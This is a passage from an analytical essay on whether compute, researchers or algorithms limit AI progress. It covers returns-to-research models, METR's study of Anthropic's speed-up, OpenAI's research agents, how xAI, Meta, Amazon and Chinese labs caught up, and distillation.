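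Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the company's largest model. This version measures experiments as research compute divided by training compute. If a company's research compute and its largest training run both grow tenfold, it can still run only as many full-size experiments as before. Leading models grew so quickly that a full-size experiment became more expensive even as each operation got cheaper.

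The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, hiring more researchers without running more full-size experiments would achieve nothing.

The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. They took that ratio from a news report about OpenAI in 2024, but Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year implies a ratio of nine to one. Using the wrong ratio would distort both results only if the true ratio changed. The assumption also fixes the number of full-size experiments a company could run, so the data can't show what happens when that number changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate of −0.10 badly wrong.

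They offer one reason to doubt the estimate of 2.58. If raw compute were the right measure, accounting for training compute should not have changed the result, but the result changed completely. This test is weaker than it looks, because they calculated research compute from training compute, so training compute was bound to explain most of the variation.

The higher estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different calculation, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but the estimate moved from above 1 to below it. With equal weights on the two inputs, a hundredfold increase in labour raises research effort about 35-fold at 2.58 and only about 7-fold at 0.89.

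Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The best test would be to randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and compute and measure how much each team achieves, but this would be expensive. A cheap substitute would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

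### Does research need large experiments?

Without good estimates, people argue from how research works. Those who expect compute to be a bottleneck point out that ideas often work in small models and fail in large ones. Researchers can think of ideas faster than they can test them, and they eventually have to try the promising ones at close to full size. The mistaken 2020 rule for balancing model size and data gives this view some support, since it came partly from small models. Small tests can also badly underestimate an idea. Most of the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs, for example, appears only at large scale.

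The opposing argument is that better researchers need less compute. They can design one experiment to answer several questions, stop a failing run early, and predict the results of a large run from smaller ones. Khatri and colleagues, for example, could predict the second half of a long RL run from the first half. Whitfill and Wu note that a team that can extrapolate reliably from experiments a thousandth of the full size can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-size experiment.

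Suppose a team has 1,000 ideas and tests each at a thousandth of full size, which takes as much compute as one full-size run. Twenty look promising, and the team retests those at a tenth of full size, which takes as much as two more. In total, it uses the compute of three full-size runs, instead of the 1,000 needed to test every idea at full size. If better judgement let the team discard half of the 20 before the second round, the total would fall to two. Small experiments can therefore save a great deal of compute, but most of the compute still used goes to retesting ideas that have already passed a first test.

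Screening ideas with small tests only works if the tests seldom reject an idea that would have worked at full size. Nobody outside the leading companies knows how often that happens.

AI may also get better at choosing experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. That suggests AI labour could save compute as well as use it.

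More efficient training methods free up less compute for experiments than one might expect. Any given experiment needs less compute, but a company usually uses the savings to build a larger model, and a full-size experiment then takes as large a share of its chips as before.

An episode at OpenAI offers weak evidence that researchers can make use of smaller models. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and certain RL projects cut their compute use on those models by 59 percent within a week. OpenAI reports that increased use of other models offset about 85 percent of the drop. Researchers had other experiments they wanted to run, but the figures don't show whether they learned as much from those experiments.

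### Returns to research

Suppose a company does manage to increase its research effort. How much better its methods become depends on how hard new improvements are to find. Whitfill and Wu use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

d*A*/d*t* = θ *A*^φ *R*^λ

Here *A* is the efficiency of the company's training methods, *R* is research effort and θ is a constant. If φ is low, new improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. λ is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

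The return to research is

λ / (1 − φ).

When research effort grows steadily, the return to research effort equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. A company that had always done ten times as much research as another would have methods ten times as efficient if the return were 1, but only about three times as efficient if it were 0.5.

A return of 1 is an important threshold if AI does all of the research. When methods become twice as efficient, the company can run about twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so research effort doubles as well. The growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to

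*A*^(φ + λ − 1).

If φ is 0.4 and λ is 0.8, the return is 1.33, and growth speeds up by about 15 percent every time efficiency doubles, even without more chips or people. If λ is only 0.4, the return is 0.67, and growth slows by about 13 percent with each doubling, so progress gradually dwindles.

This assumes that the extra AI researchers aren't waiting for experiments. If the elasticity of substitution is below 1 and compute is fixed, research effort is capped however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then keep accelerating only if φ were above 1, meaning that discoveries made further discoveries so much easier that a constant number of human researchers would have been enough to sustain the acceleration. Whitfill and Wu consider a φ above 1 fairly implausible.

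Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out how close AI companies are to self-sustaining acceleration, allowing for the fact that people still do much of the research. They assumed that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which gives a return of 1. They measured capability on Epoch AI's broad index, which rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of *e*, or 2.72. Acceleration then sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research effort by more than

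1 / 6.5 ≈ 15 percent.

For the actual figure, they used Anthropic's engineers, who reported that AI made them about four times as productive in early 2026. Claude's score had risen by 16 points since February 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. That works out at

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. But they also think each point is becoming more valuable, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

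The threshold is very sensitive to the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Here is the same calculation with three of the estimates from earlier, keeping the assumption that research effort triples each year:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research | Increase in effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold, with data and model size fixed | 0.43 | 36 percent |
| 3-fold, the 2024 estimate for pretraining | 1 | 15 percent |
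| 10-fold, Epoch AI's best guess with post-training | 2.1 | 7 percent |

The 9 percent figure is already above the threshold with the tenfold estimate, but far below it with the lowest. So the calculation mostly shows which numbers outsiders would need, including the growth rate of research effort. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year.

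### What the models leave out

The top row of the table is there because some improvements become more valuable as compute grows. Most models of AI research ignore this. They assume that capability depends on efficiency times training compute:

*C* = *A* × *T*

so that better methods can always make up for missing compute. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

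where better methods help only if there is enough compute to use them. Suppose *T* is 100. Raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 does nothing until the company buys more chips. If reality is even partly like this, a return to research that analysts measured while compute was growing quickly would be too optimistic for a period when it isn't.

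They also reply that researchers may have found improvements that suit large models because they were looking for those. A company that expected to get no more chips would have good reason to look for methods that work well on the chips it has, as some university groups already do. Nobody knows how many such methods exist.

Another complication is that AI may speed up only some parts of the work. If a training run needs two processes and their costs add up, overall efficiency follows

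1 / *A* = 1 / *A*₁ + 1 / *A*₂.

When the two processes cost the same, making one of them free only doubles overall efficiency. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall. AI will probably help most where a program can quickly check the result, such as making code run faster, and least with new network designs, which are expensive to test.

In practice, companies keep adding compute, because better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. This growth makes a compute bottleneck less of a permanent barrier, although factories still have to make the chips.

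For Magma, the returns don't have to be above 1, because a low return only means that progress takes more research effort. The more serious problem is that all of these models assume that research effort produces progress smoothly at some rate. That is reasonable for the many small improvements that make training cheaper. But if the scientist model needs one particular idea that nobody has had, the equations give no estimate of how much research is needed to find that idea.

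### Buying AI research labour

A company can now get research labour by running its own models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as many different tasks that all have to get done, and describes two ways better AI adds to this labour. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more of the tasks that AI can already handle, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do.

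If no task can replace another and people must do 10 percent of the work, AI can speed up the whole by at most ten times, even with unlimited copies. Cutting the human share to 5 percent would raise the limit to 20 times. Buying more copies of the same model therefore brings diminishing returns unless better models take over more of the remaining tasks. The analysis deliberately leaves out bottlenecks in experiment compute, which would lower these limits.

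So far, AI agents seem to stop finding improvements at a lower level of spending than people do. Cunningham and colleagues report that when METR let agents spend increasing amounts on the NanoGPT speedrun, the agents found some speed-ups cheaply but roughly stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars per run. Spending on human labour kept producing results for longer. The agents' result comes from a single run on one small problem, and newer models may well do better.

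It is surprisingly hard to measure how much AI helps researchers. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company reports that each engineer was contributing eight times as many lines of code a day by the second quarter of 2026, and adds that this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. METR (2026) showed that the same eightfold increase fits two very different situations:

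- Coding and other research work are poor substitutes. AI makes coding at least 23 times faster, and researchers spend much less time on it because other work now holds them up. Overall, they become about 2.75 times as productive.
- Coding can easily replace other research work. AI makes coding only 4.2 times faster, and researchers nearly double the time they spend on it.

Surveys don't settle the matter either. In a METR survey of technical workers, the median estimates were that AI increased the value of their work 1.4- to 2-fold and their speed threefold. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that people tend to overestimate the benefit (METR 2026). An earlier METR trial found that experienced programmers took about 20 percent longer with early-2025 AI tools. METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but many developers refused to take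 part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too low (METR 2026).

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a precise meaning for the Anthropic engineers' fourfold figure. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between its current position and a world without AI help in which every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Such indifference seems very unlikely if the model mainly helped with code.

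### METR's study of Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's study of Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR examined whether the company's progress had sped up and how much of any speedup came from AI. Anthropic gave METR data on training compute, the efficiency of its methods and the scores of unreleased models, and METR interviewed about 15 staff members.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of the capability index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

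The unreleased models affect this result. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. That explanation is much harder to defend once the later internal models are included.

METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, but considered this figure very uncertain. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have progressed at 1.2 times the old pace without AI and progressed at twice the old pace with it, which is about 1.7 times as fast.

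That is far less than Anthropic's employees reported. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, people using the best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. But even if the answers were right, a company's pace could rise much less than its employees' productivity. In the formula for research effort, with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, 12 times as much labour raises effort only 1.8-fold. This is close to METR's figure, but that could easily be a coincidence.

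METR found no evidence that algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. This is the best available evidence against a compute bottleneck. However, METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the study and isn't confident in its assessment. Outsiders can't check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

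METR also gave reasons why the speed-up might be smaller than it looks. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's warning that progress may have sped up only on tasks that a program or a model can grade. Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been better than the data suggest, which would exaggerate the recent speed-up.

nostalgebraist suggested that Anthropic began using RL for reasoning on a large scale at about the time its progress sped up, which could also explain the timing. Companies had been spending little on RL, so they could increase that spending very quickly for a while. *METR Time Horizons* describes a similar change across the industry, with time horizons growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts a slower pace once RL takes up a sizable share of compute. If this is right, Anthropic's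 speedup was a temporary boost from scaling up a known method and owed little to AI researchers.

METR's finding about training compute doesn't fully answer this objection, because total compute could have grown at its usual rate while Anthropic moved more of it to RL. METR had separate data on RL and may have ruled this out in a passage that Anthropic redacted. METR says that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since. The next year or two should help separate the explanations, because a boost from RL should fade as RL spending catches up with pretraining, while a boost from AI research should continue or grow.

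### OpenAI's research agents

OpenAI has published more about what its agents do than about how much they speed up its progress. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Over a year of 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000, about as much as a good salary. Running its own models costs OpenAI less than the list price, however.

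OpenAI's staff find the agents especially good at troubleshooting the systems that run experiments, and one team has stopped holding help sessions. Success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July, but the agents usually still needed human help with longer tasks. In the six months to July, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

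High-level planning also made up a tiny share of the text that agents produced. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but its compute had also grown a lot. The company expects the tasks hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, and says that compute may matter more as other obstacles shrink. So the extra labour that OpenAI can buy mostly carries out research that people have chosen. Magma could use such labour to work through a long list of plausible ideas, which might turn up better training methods, but people would still have to decide which directions to pursue.

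## What differences between AI companies show

Nobody has run an experiment to separate the effects of compute, staff and methods, but AI companies have these in very different proportions. If a company with a vast number of chips builds a weak model, chips alone can't be enough, and if one with few chips builds a strong model, its rivals could perhaps have managed with fewer. Neither comparison is conclusive, partly because the companies also differ in know-how, the unpublished skill of making known methods work.

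An experienced engineer might recognize in the first hours of a training run that it will fail later, or know which of two similar-looking datasets will improve a model more. Such skill isn't a discovery in the sense used here, because the methods are public and a patient team could find the right settings by trial and error. Adding more chips doesn't provide it either. People mostly learn it by training large models.

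In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes guesses that careful tuning to the hardware could make a hasty first version of a training setup about 20 times as fast, and that a threefold gain may still remain after many months of work. If the first guess is right, a company stuck with the hasty version would get $50 million worth of training from $1 billion of compute. OpenAI's long stall in pretraining suggests that even a leading company can run into trouble.

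### Rich companies that were behind

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with eleven others, most of them from leading AI groups. One, Igor Babuschkin, had helped lead the AlphaStar project, and another, Jimmy Ba, had co-invented Adam, an optimiser that most language models later used. The company raised about $12 billion in 2024. It built a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis in 122 days, then doubled it to 200,000. At roughly $30,000 each, the chips alone would have cost about $6 billion.

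Grok 4 came out in July 2025, 28 months after xAI was founded. It scored 147.4 on Epoch AI's broad index, about level with OpenAI's o3. Its training used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cost about $1.25 billion at the chip price in the K2 estimate. GPT-5 scored 150.0 with a much smaller training run, although outsiders' compute estimates for both models are speculative. xAI seems to have made up for less efficient training by doing more of it, including RL on an unusually large scale. This is good evidence that money can get a company to the frontier with known methods, but xAI had experienced people from the start, so it doesn't show that money could do so without them.

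Meta had both money and experience, but its Llama 4 models disappointed developers in April 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts its earlier Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, only 71 days behind the best closed models. Meta didn't obviously lack chips, since Mark Zuckerberg had said it was training the Llama 4 models on more than 100,000 of them. The largest model, Behemoth, probably took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, not far below Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. Meta never released Behemoth's weights (the trained parameters), as @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* notes. SemiAnalysis blamed several technical decisions, including an attention scheme that cut long texts into chunks and a change, partway through the run, in how the model assigned tokens to its experts. If that's right, Meta lacked know-how more than compute.

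Meta then spent heavily on people. In June 2025 it agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a data company, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. It also hired researchers from rivals, reportedly offering some more than $100 million. Fifty people at $100 million each would cost $5 billion, compared with Meta's capital spending of about $72 billion in 2025.

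Meta took about a year to recover. Muse Spark, which it released in April 2026, scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, a level that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached two months earlier. Meta reported that its new pretraining recipe needed less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 4 Maverick, a smaller model in the same series as Behemoth, to reach the same capability. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold a year across the whole field, so Meta may mostly have caught up with what other companies had learned rather than made new discoveries.

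The new staff probably helped a lot, though outsiders can't tell how much of that came from skill and how much from knowing their former employers' secret methods. Magma could fairly hire people for their skill, but if they brought unpublished algorithms, it would no longer be relying on published methods.

Amazon had chips long before it had a strong model of its own. By December 2025 it had deployed more than 500,000 of its in-house chips to help train Anthropic's models, according to Asianet Newsable's *Amazon Stock Rises On New Chip Debut Aimed At Nvidia And Google*. Amazon's own Nova 2 Pro had improved a great deal but still trailed the leading models, according to The Decoder's *Amazon's Nova 2 undercuts OpenAI and Google on price*. Because those chips were used for Anthropic's models, Nova's weakness is little evidence of what Amazon's researchers could have done with them.

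That month Amazon put its AI models, chips and quantum computing under one executive, Peter DeSantis, and chose Pieter Abbeel, a leading researcher in robotics and reinforcement learning, to run its work on base models. *OpenAI has ChatGPT, Anthropic has Claude, Google has Gemini* cites a Bloomberg report that Amazon later moved staff and compute from most of the Nova models to Abbeel's project. Amazon also planned about $200 billion of capital spending for 2026, though that includes warehouses and computing for customers as well as its own models.

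The result was Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December 2026. Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model* says it took about six months to build, not counting the time Amazon spent preparing. Almost a year passed between the reorganisation and the release. DeSantis said the company had gone quiet because it needed to "retool", according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026).

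Ergo is a mixture-of-experts Transformer, so the basic design is familiar. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* gives Amazon's estimate that on unseen code it is 19.6 times as compute-efficient as the base version of Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025. Over 17 months, that is

19.6^(12/17) ≈ 8

or eightfold a year. Amazon also measured a loss of 0.1559 per byte of code, against 0.1564 for Moonshot's much newer Kimi K3.1 Pro. (Counting by bytes avoids the problem of different tokenisers.)

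The finished model doesn't do as well as these losses suggest. Raschka puts Ergo 175 days behind the closed frontier at its release, compared with 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Expansión's *Amazon desafía a las IA chinas con un modelo abierto* (2026) reports that Ergo solved 65.4 percent of the tasks on one of Amazon's own software tests, while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 85.3 percent at about ten times the cost per task. If loss on code is a fair measure of Amazon's pretraining, the company seems to have caught up faster in pretraining than in post-training.

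Money got all three companies close to the frontier. Meta and Amazon already had a large supply of chips, but that had not been enough. Meta improved after it changed who ran the work and how, and Amazon did too, though the evidence there is less clear. Know-how was probably the scarcer input, but a company that already has billions of dollars and a large cluster can buy it within a year or two.

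### Developers short of chips

In early 2024, people in the industry thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind American ones. One analyst put the gap at two to three years. The Straits Times' *China’s rush to dominate AI comes with a twist* reported that 01.AI, a start-up with a top-ranked open model, had used some of the technology in Meta's LLaMA. American export controls were also making the best chips hard to get.

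DeepSeek changed this impression by releasing DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model, a month later. Its published methods included two new algorithms: multi-head latent attention and a way to spread work evenly across experts without adding a penalty to the loss. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which saves memory and time but is closer to engineering for particular hardware than to a new algorithm.

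DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that is

2.788 million × $2 ≈ $5.6 million.

DeepSeek's figure of about $5.6 million covered only the final training run, though many people took it for the cost of building the model. DeepSeek had said clearly that the figure left out earlier research and trial runs, and it also leaves out salaries and much of the cost of data. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history, about 90 times that figure. A rival could repeat the final run for a few million dollars, but only because DeepSeek had already paid to work out how to train the model.

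Moonshot followed a similar path. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with a trillion parameters that uses 32 billion of them per token and learned from 15.5 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, pretraining took

6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

or about $7.5 million at the price in the K2 Team's case. (The K2 Team in Abu Dhabi has no connection with Kimi K2.) The figure again covers only one run.

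Moonshot used an optimiser called Muon, which gets more out of each token than the usual choice but can make large runs unstable because attention scores grow without limit. Moonshot's fix, QK-clip, scales down the parameters that produce the largest score whenever that score passes a threshold. Pretraining then finished without any sudden jumps in the loss, while the K2 Team rewound its run 40 times. Keeping an unstable run going takes know-how, and Moonshot turned part of that skill into a rule anyone can copy, so the line between know-how and algorithms moves as people publish.

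Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, owed less to any one idea than DeepSeek's R1, which succeeded because DeepSeek had switched quickly to reasoning models. In *Kimi K3*, Lambert writes that Moonshot scaled up the known ingredients of data, algorithms, architecture, tools and environments, with far fewer resources than OpenAI or Anthropic. Moonshot reports a 2.5-fold efficiency gain over its previous generation, which suggests that new methods still mattered.

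An export ban doesn't show how much compute a Chinese company has, because the company may use chips in other countries. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025).

Magic, a small American start-up, is a more extreme case. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $500,000. A run ten times larger, costing about $4 million, beat every publicly available open base model on prediction error. Magic says it had to look for better algorithms because it doesn't have 100,000 chips. The results suggest that research can replace a great deal of pretraining compute, but they cover only base models, and the $4 million doesn't include the cost of the earlier research.

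### How far behind they are

DeepSeek and Moonshot release their models' weights, so anyone can download and test them. Raschka measures such a model's lag from the day a public closed model first matched its score on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before the Kimi weights came out. No open model had beaten that score by 3 December 2026, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Claude Fable 5.2 led that day with 368.

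Other measures give a somewhat longer lag:

| Measure | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's index, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI's broad index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla's fit to METR's time horizons, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI's estimate for cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The Mozilla figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, which notes that Mozilla campaigns for open models. The cybersecurity figure is from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In *Prediction* (June 2026), Doubleword found that the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months. The lag was shrinking on one index, and Doubleword extended that trend to calculate, partly as a joke, that the gap would disappear on 3 December.

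All these comparisons use public models. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) notes that closed companies sometimes hold back their best models, so the true gap is probably wider.

### How much distillation explains

The Chinese results would be weaker evidence that cheap methods work if the developers had learned mainly from American models. The Next Web reported that in September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation is legal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors.

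American officials had already raised distillation with the Chinese side in Chengdu in July. According to NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, the Chinese side defended it as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no firm promises. The same article describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for an Alibaba model. The records show that distillation is common, but not how much it improved the leading Chinese models.

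A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap between US and Chinese models. But two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, and neither estimated how much distillation contributed.

Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had traced over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, all through fraudulent accounts. If each exchange contained 5,000 tokens, Moonshot got about 17 billion tokens, or a thousandth of Kimi K2's pretraining data. That is far too little to account for most of the model's knowledge, but it could have made a large difference to post-training, where a few thousand good examples can change how a model works. Anthropic could only count the exchanges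 it detected, and other companies' models may have supplied more.

Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 competed with Claude Sonnet 4.6 without learning from a stronger teacher model, and it used only about twice as much pretraining compute as Moonshot's Kimi K2. So a developer can get fairly close to the frontier without a stronger teacher, though this doesn't show whether Moonshot could have got within three months of the frontier without one.

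Distillation is probably an important reason Chinese companies catch up so quickly, but it probably doesn't account for most of their models' ability. They needed strong base models before a few billion tokens of demonstrations could help much. American companies benefit from Chinese work too. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent US developers now build products on Chinese open models.

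### Following is cheaper than leading

Epoch AI's figures show how little compute a follower can need:

| Earlier model | Compute (FLOP) | Later model with a similar score | Compute (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | DeepSeek-R1 update, May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 8 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 119 |
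| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 86 |

The 119-fold difference in the middle row overstates how much methods improved in those five months. Grok 4 used a lot of compute for its score even when it came out, so any later model that matched it would look efficient by comparison. OpenAI's o3 had reached nearly the same level earlier, but no one outside OpenAI has a good estimate of its compute. Models that used as much compute for their scores as Grok 4 did could also have inflated MIRI's estimate that the compute needed falls 16- to 60-fold a year. But leaving out two such models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, only lowers the top of the range to about 44, which is still a fast fall. Distillation and training aimed at well-known benchmarks probably account for some of it.

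A follower also avoids paying for the leader's failed attempts. Suppose a leading company spends $1 billion trying 20 approaches at $50 million each, and one works. A follower that knows which one worked can repeat it for $50 million, or for $5 million (0.5 percent of what the leader spent) once methods are ten times as efficient. But finding the next approach may cost as much as ever. The follower can benefit even if the leader doesn't publish the method, as DeepSeek's quick response to o1 showed.

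In Raschka's data, which go back to May 2024, none of the efficient developers has overtaken the leaders on a broad index. This suggests that efficient methods alone are not enough to advance the frontier, but it is only moderate evidence, because the leaders can adopt every method that DeepSeek and Moonshot publish and run it on many more chips. When a discovery that saves compute helps a poorer company catch up, a richer one can therefore use it to pull ahead again.

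## How an unknown algorithm could change the assessment

A rich company can easily adjust to a discovery that saves compute, but other discoveries could change how useful its money is. One might give models an ability that today's training methods couldn't produce at any affordable scale. Another might make huge clusters and thousands of graders unnecessary. Nobody can assess an algorithm that doesn't exist yet, but we can work out what each kind of discovery would change and look for evidence that today's methods are missing something.

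### Four kinds of advance

The simplest advance would give the same ability with less compute. Suppose known methods need 10²⁸ FLOP to produce the scientist model. At the chip price used earlier, that run costs $25 billion, which a large company could afford. An algorithm ten times as efficient would cut the cost to $2.5 billion and let more organisations compete, but Magma could still have succeeded without it.

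An algorithm could also make each addition of compute improve a model more, as the Transformer did. A company without that algorithm might keep up for years by buying more compute, until it could no longer afford the next increase.

A more serious possibility for Magma is that the scientist model needs an ability that known methods can't produce at any affordable price. People who think these methods are missing something usually point to learning on the job from a few experiences and retaining what was learned.

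Finally, an algorithm might make much of the current recipe unnecessary. A system that learned mainly from its own experience might need few tasks or graders, and might not use gradient descent.

| What the advance would do | "Known methods work at some price" | "Known methods work at a payable price" |
|---|---|---|
| Give the same ability for less compute | Still true | Still true if the old price was payable |
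| Make added compute worth more | Still true | True for easier targets, perhaps false for harder ones |
| Give a necessary ability that was out of affordable reach | True only if known methods would get there eventually | False |
| Reduce the need for tasks, graders or gradient descent | Unaffected | Unaffected wherever Magma can buy good tasks and grading |

The claim that resources explain most past progress would survive all four, because a discovery made tomorrow can't change what drove progress until today.

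An algorithm's place in the table depends on how much compute the scientist model needs, which nobody knows. If known methods need 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10²⁸, the run would cost $25 trillion, more than Magma can pay. A thousandfold saving would bring the price back to $25 billion, so whether anyone could build the model would depend on an ordinary gain in efficiency.

### How much a person learns from

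People are the best evidence that a better learning algorithm exists. Suppose someone hears and reads 30,000 words a day for 20 years. That comes to

30,000 × 365 × 20 ≈ 220 million words,

or around 290 million tokens. The K2 flagship's 15.1 trillion tokens of pretraining are about 50,000 times as many. Even a person who took in 100,000 words a day would have met only about a fifteen-thousandth as much text.

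The comparison is partly unfair because the model learns far more facts than a person does. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* suggests that AI models may hold more raw knowledge than 100,000 people combined. A model that needed only one adult's knowledge could presumably be trained on less text. But language models trained on a few hundred million tokens are much less capable than an adult, so breadth of knowledge can't explain the whole gap.

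People also learn through their other senses. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second. That gives

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

At four bytes per token, the K2 flagship's pretraining text is about 6 × 10¹³ bytes, half as much data as the child has received. Most of the child's data is highly repetitive, though, since one moment looks much like the next, and hardly any of it is about chemistry or law. People who are blind from birth also learn to speak, reason and do science. Sight probably explains some, but not most, of the difference in how much text people and models need.

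Evolution is the other obvious explanation. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs at two bits each, so it can hold at most 750 million bytes. The K2 flagship's parameters take up about 750 billion bytes at two bytes each. A baby therefore can't inherit anything like a pretrained model's store of knowledge. The genome does have room for a good learning algorithm and some helpful starting assumptions, which is what someone looking for a new algorithm hopes to find. In this respect evolution resembles research more than pretraining. However, evolution required a very large search, and its success doesn't mean that people will soon find the same thing.

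The gap in compute is much smaller. The central estimate in Cotra's 2020 forecast was that a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, or about 10²⁴ over 32 years. The K2 flagship's pretraining took about twice that. The brain estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but current models seem to be inefficient mainly in the number of examples they need.

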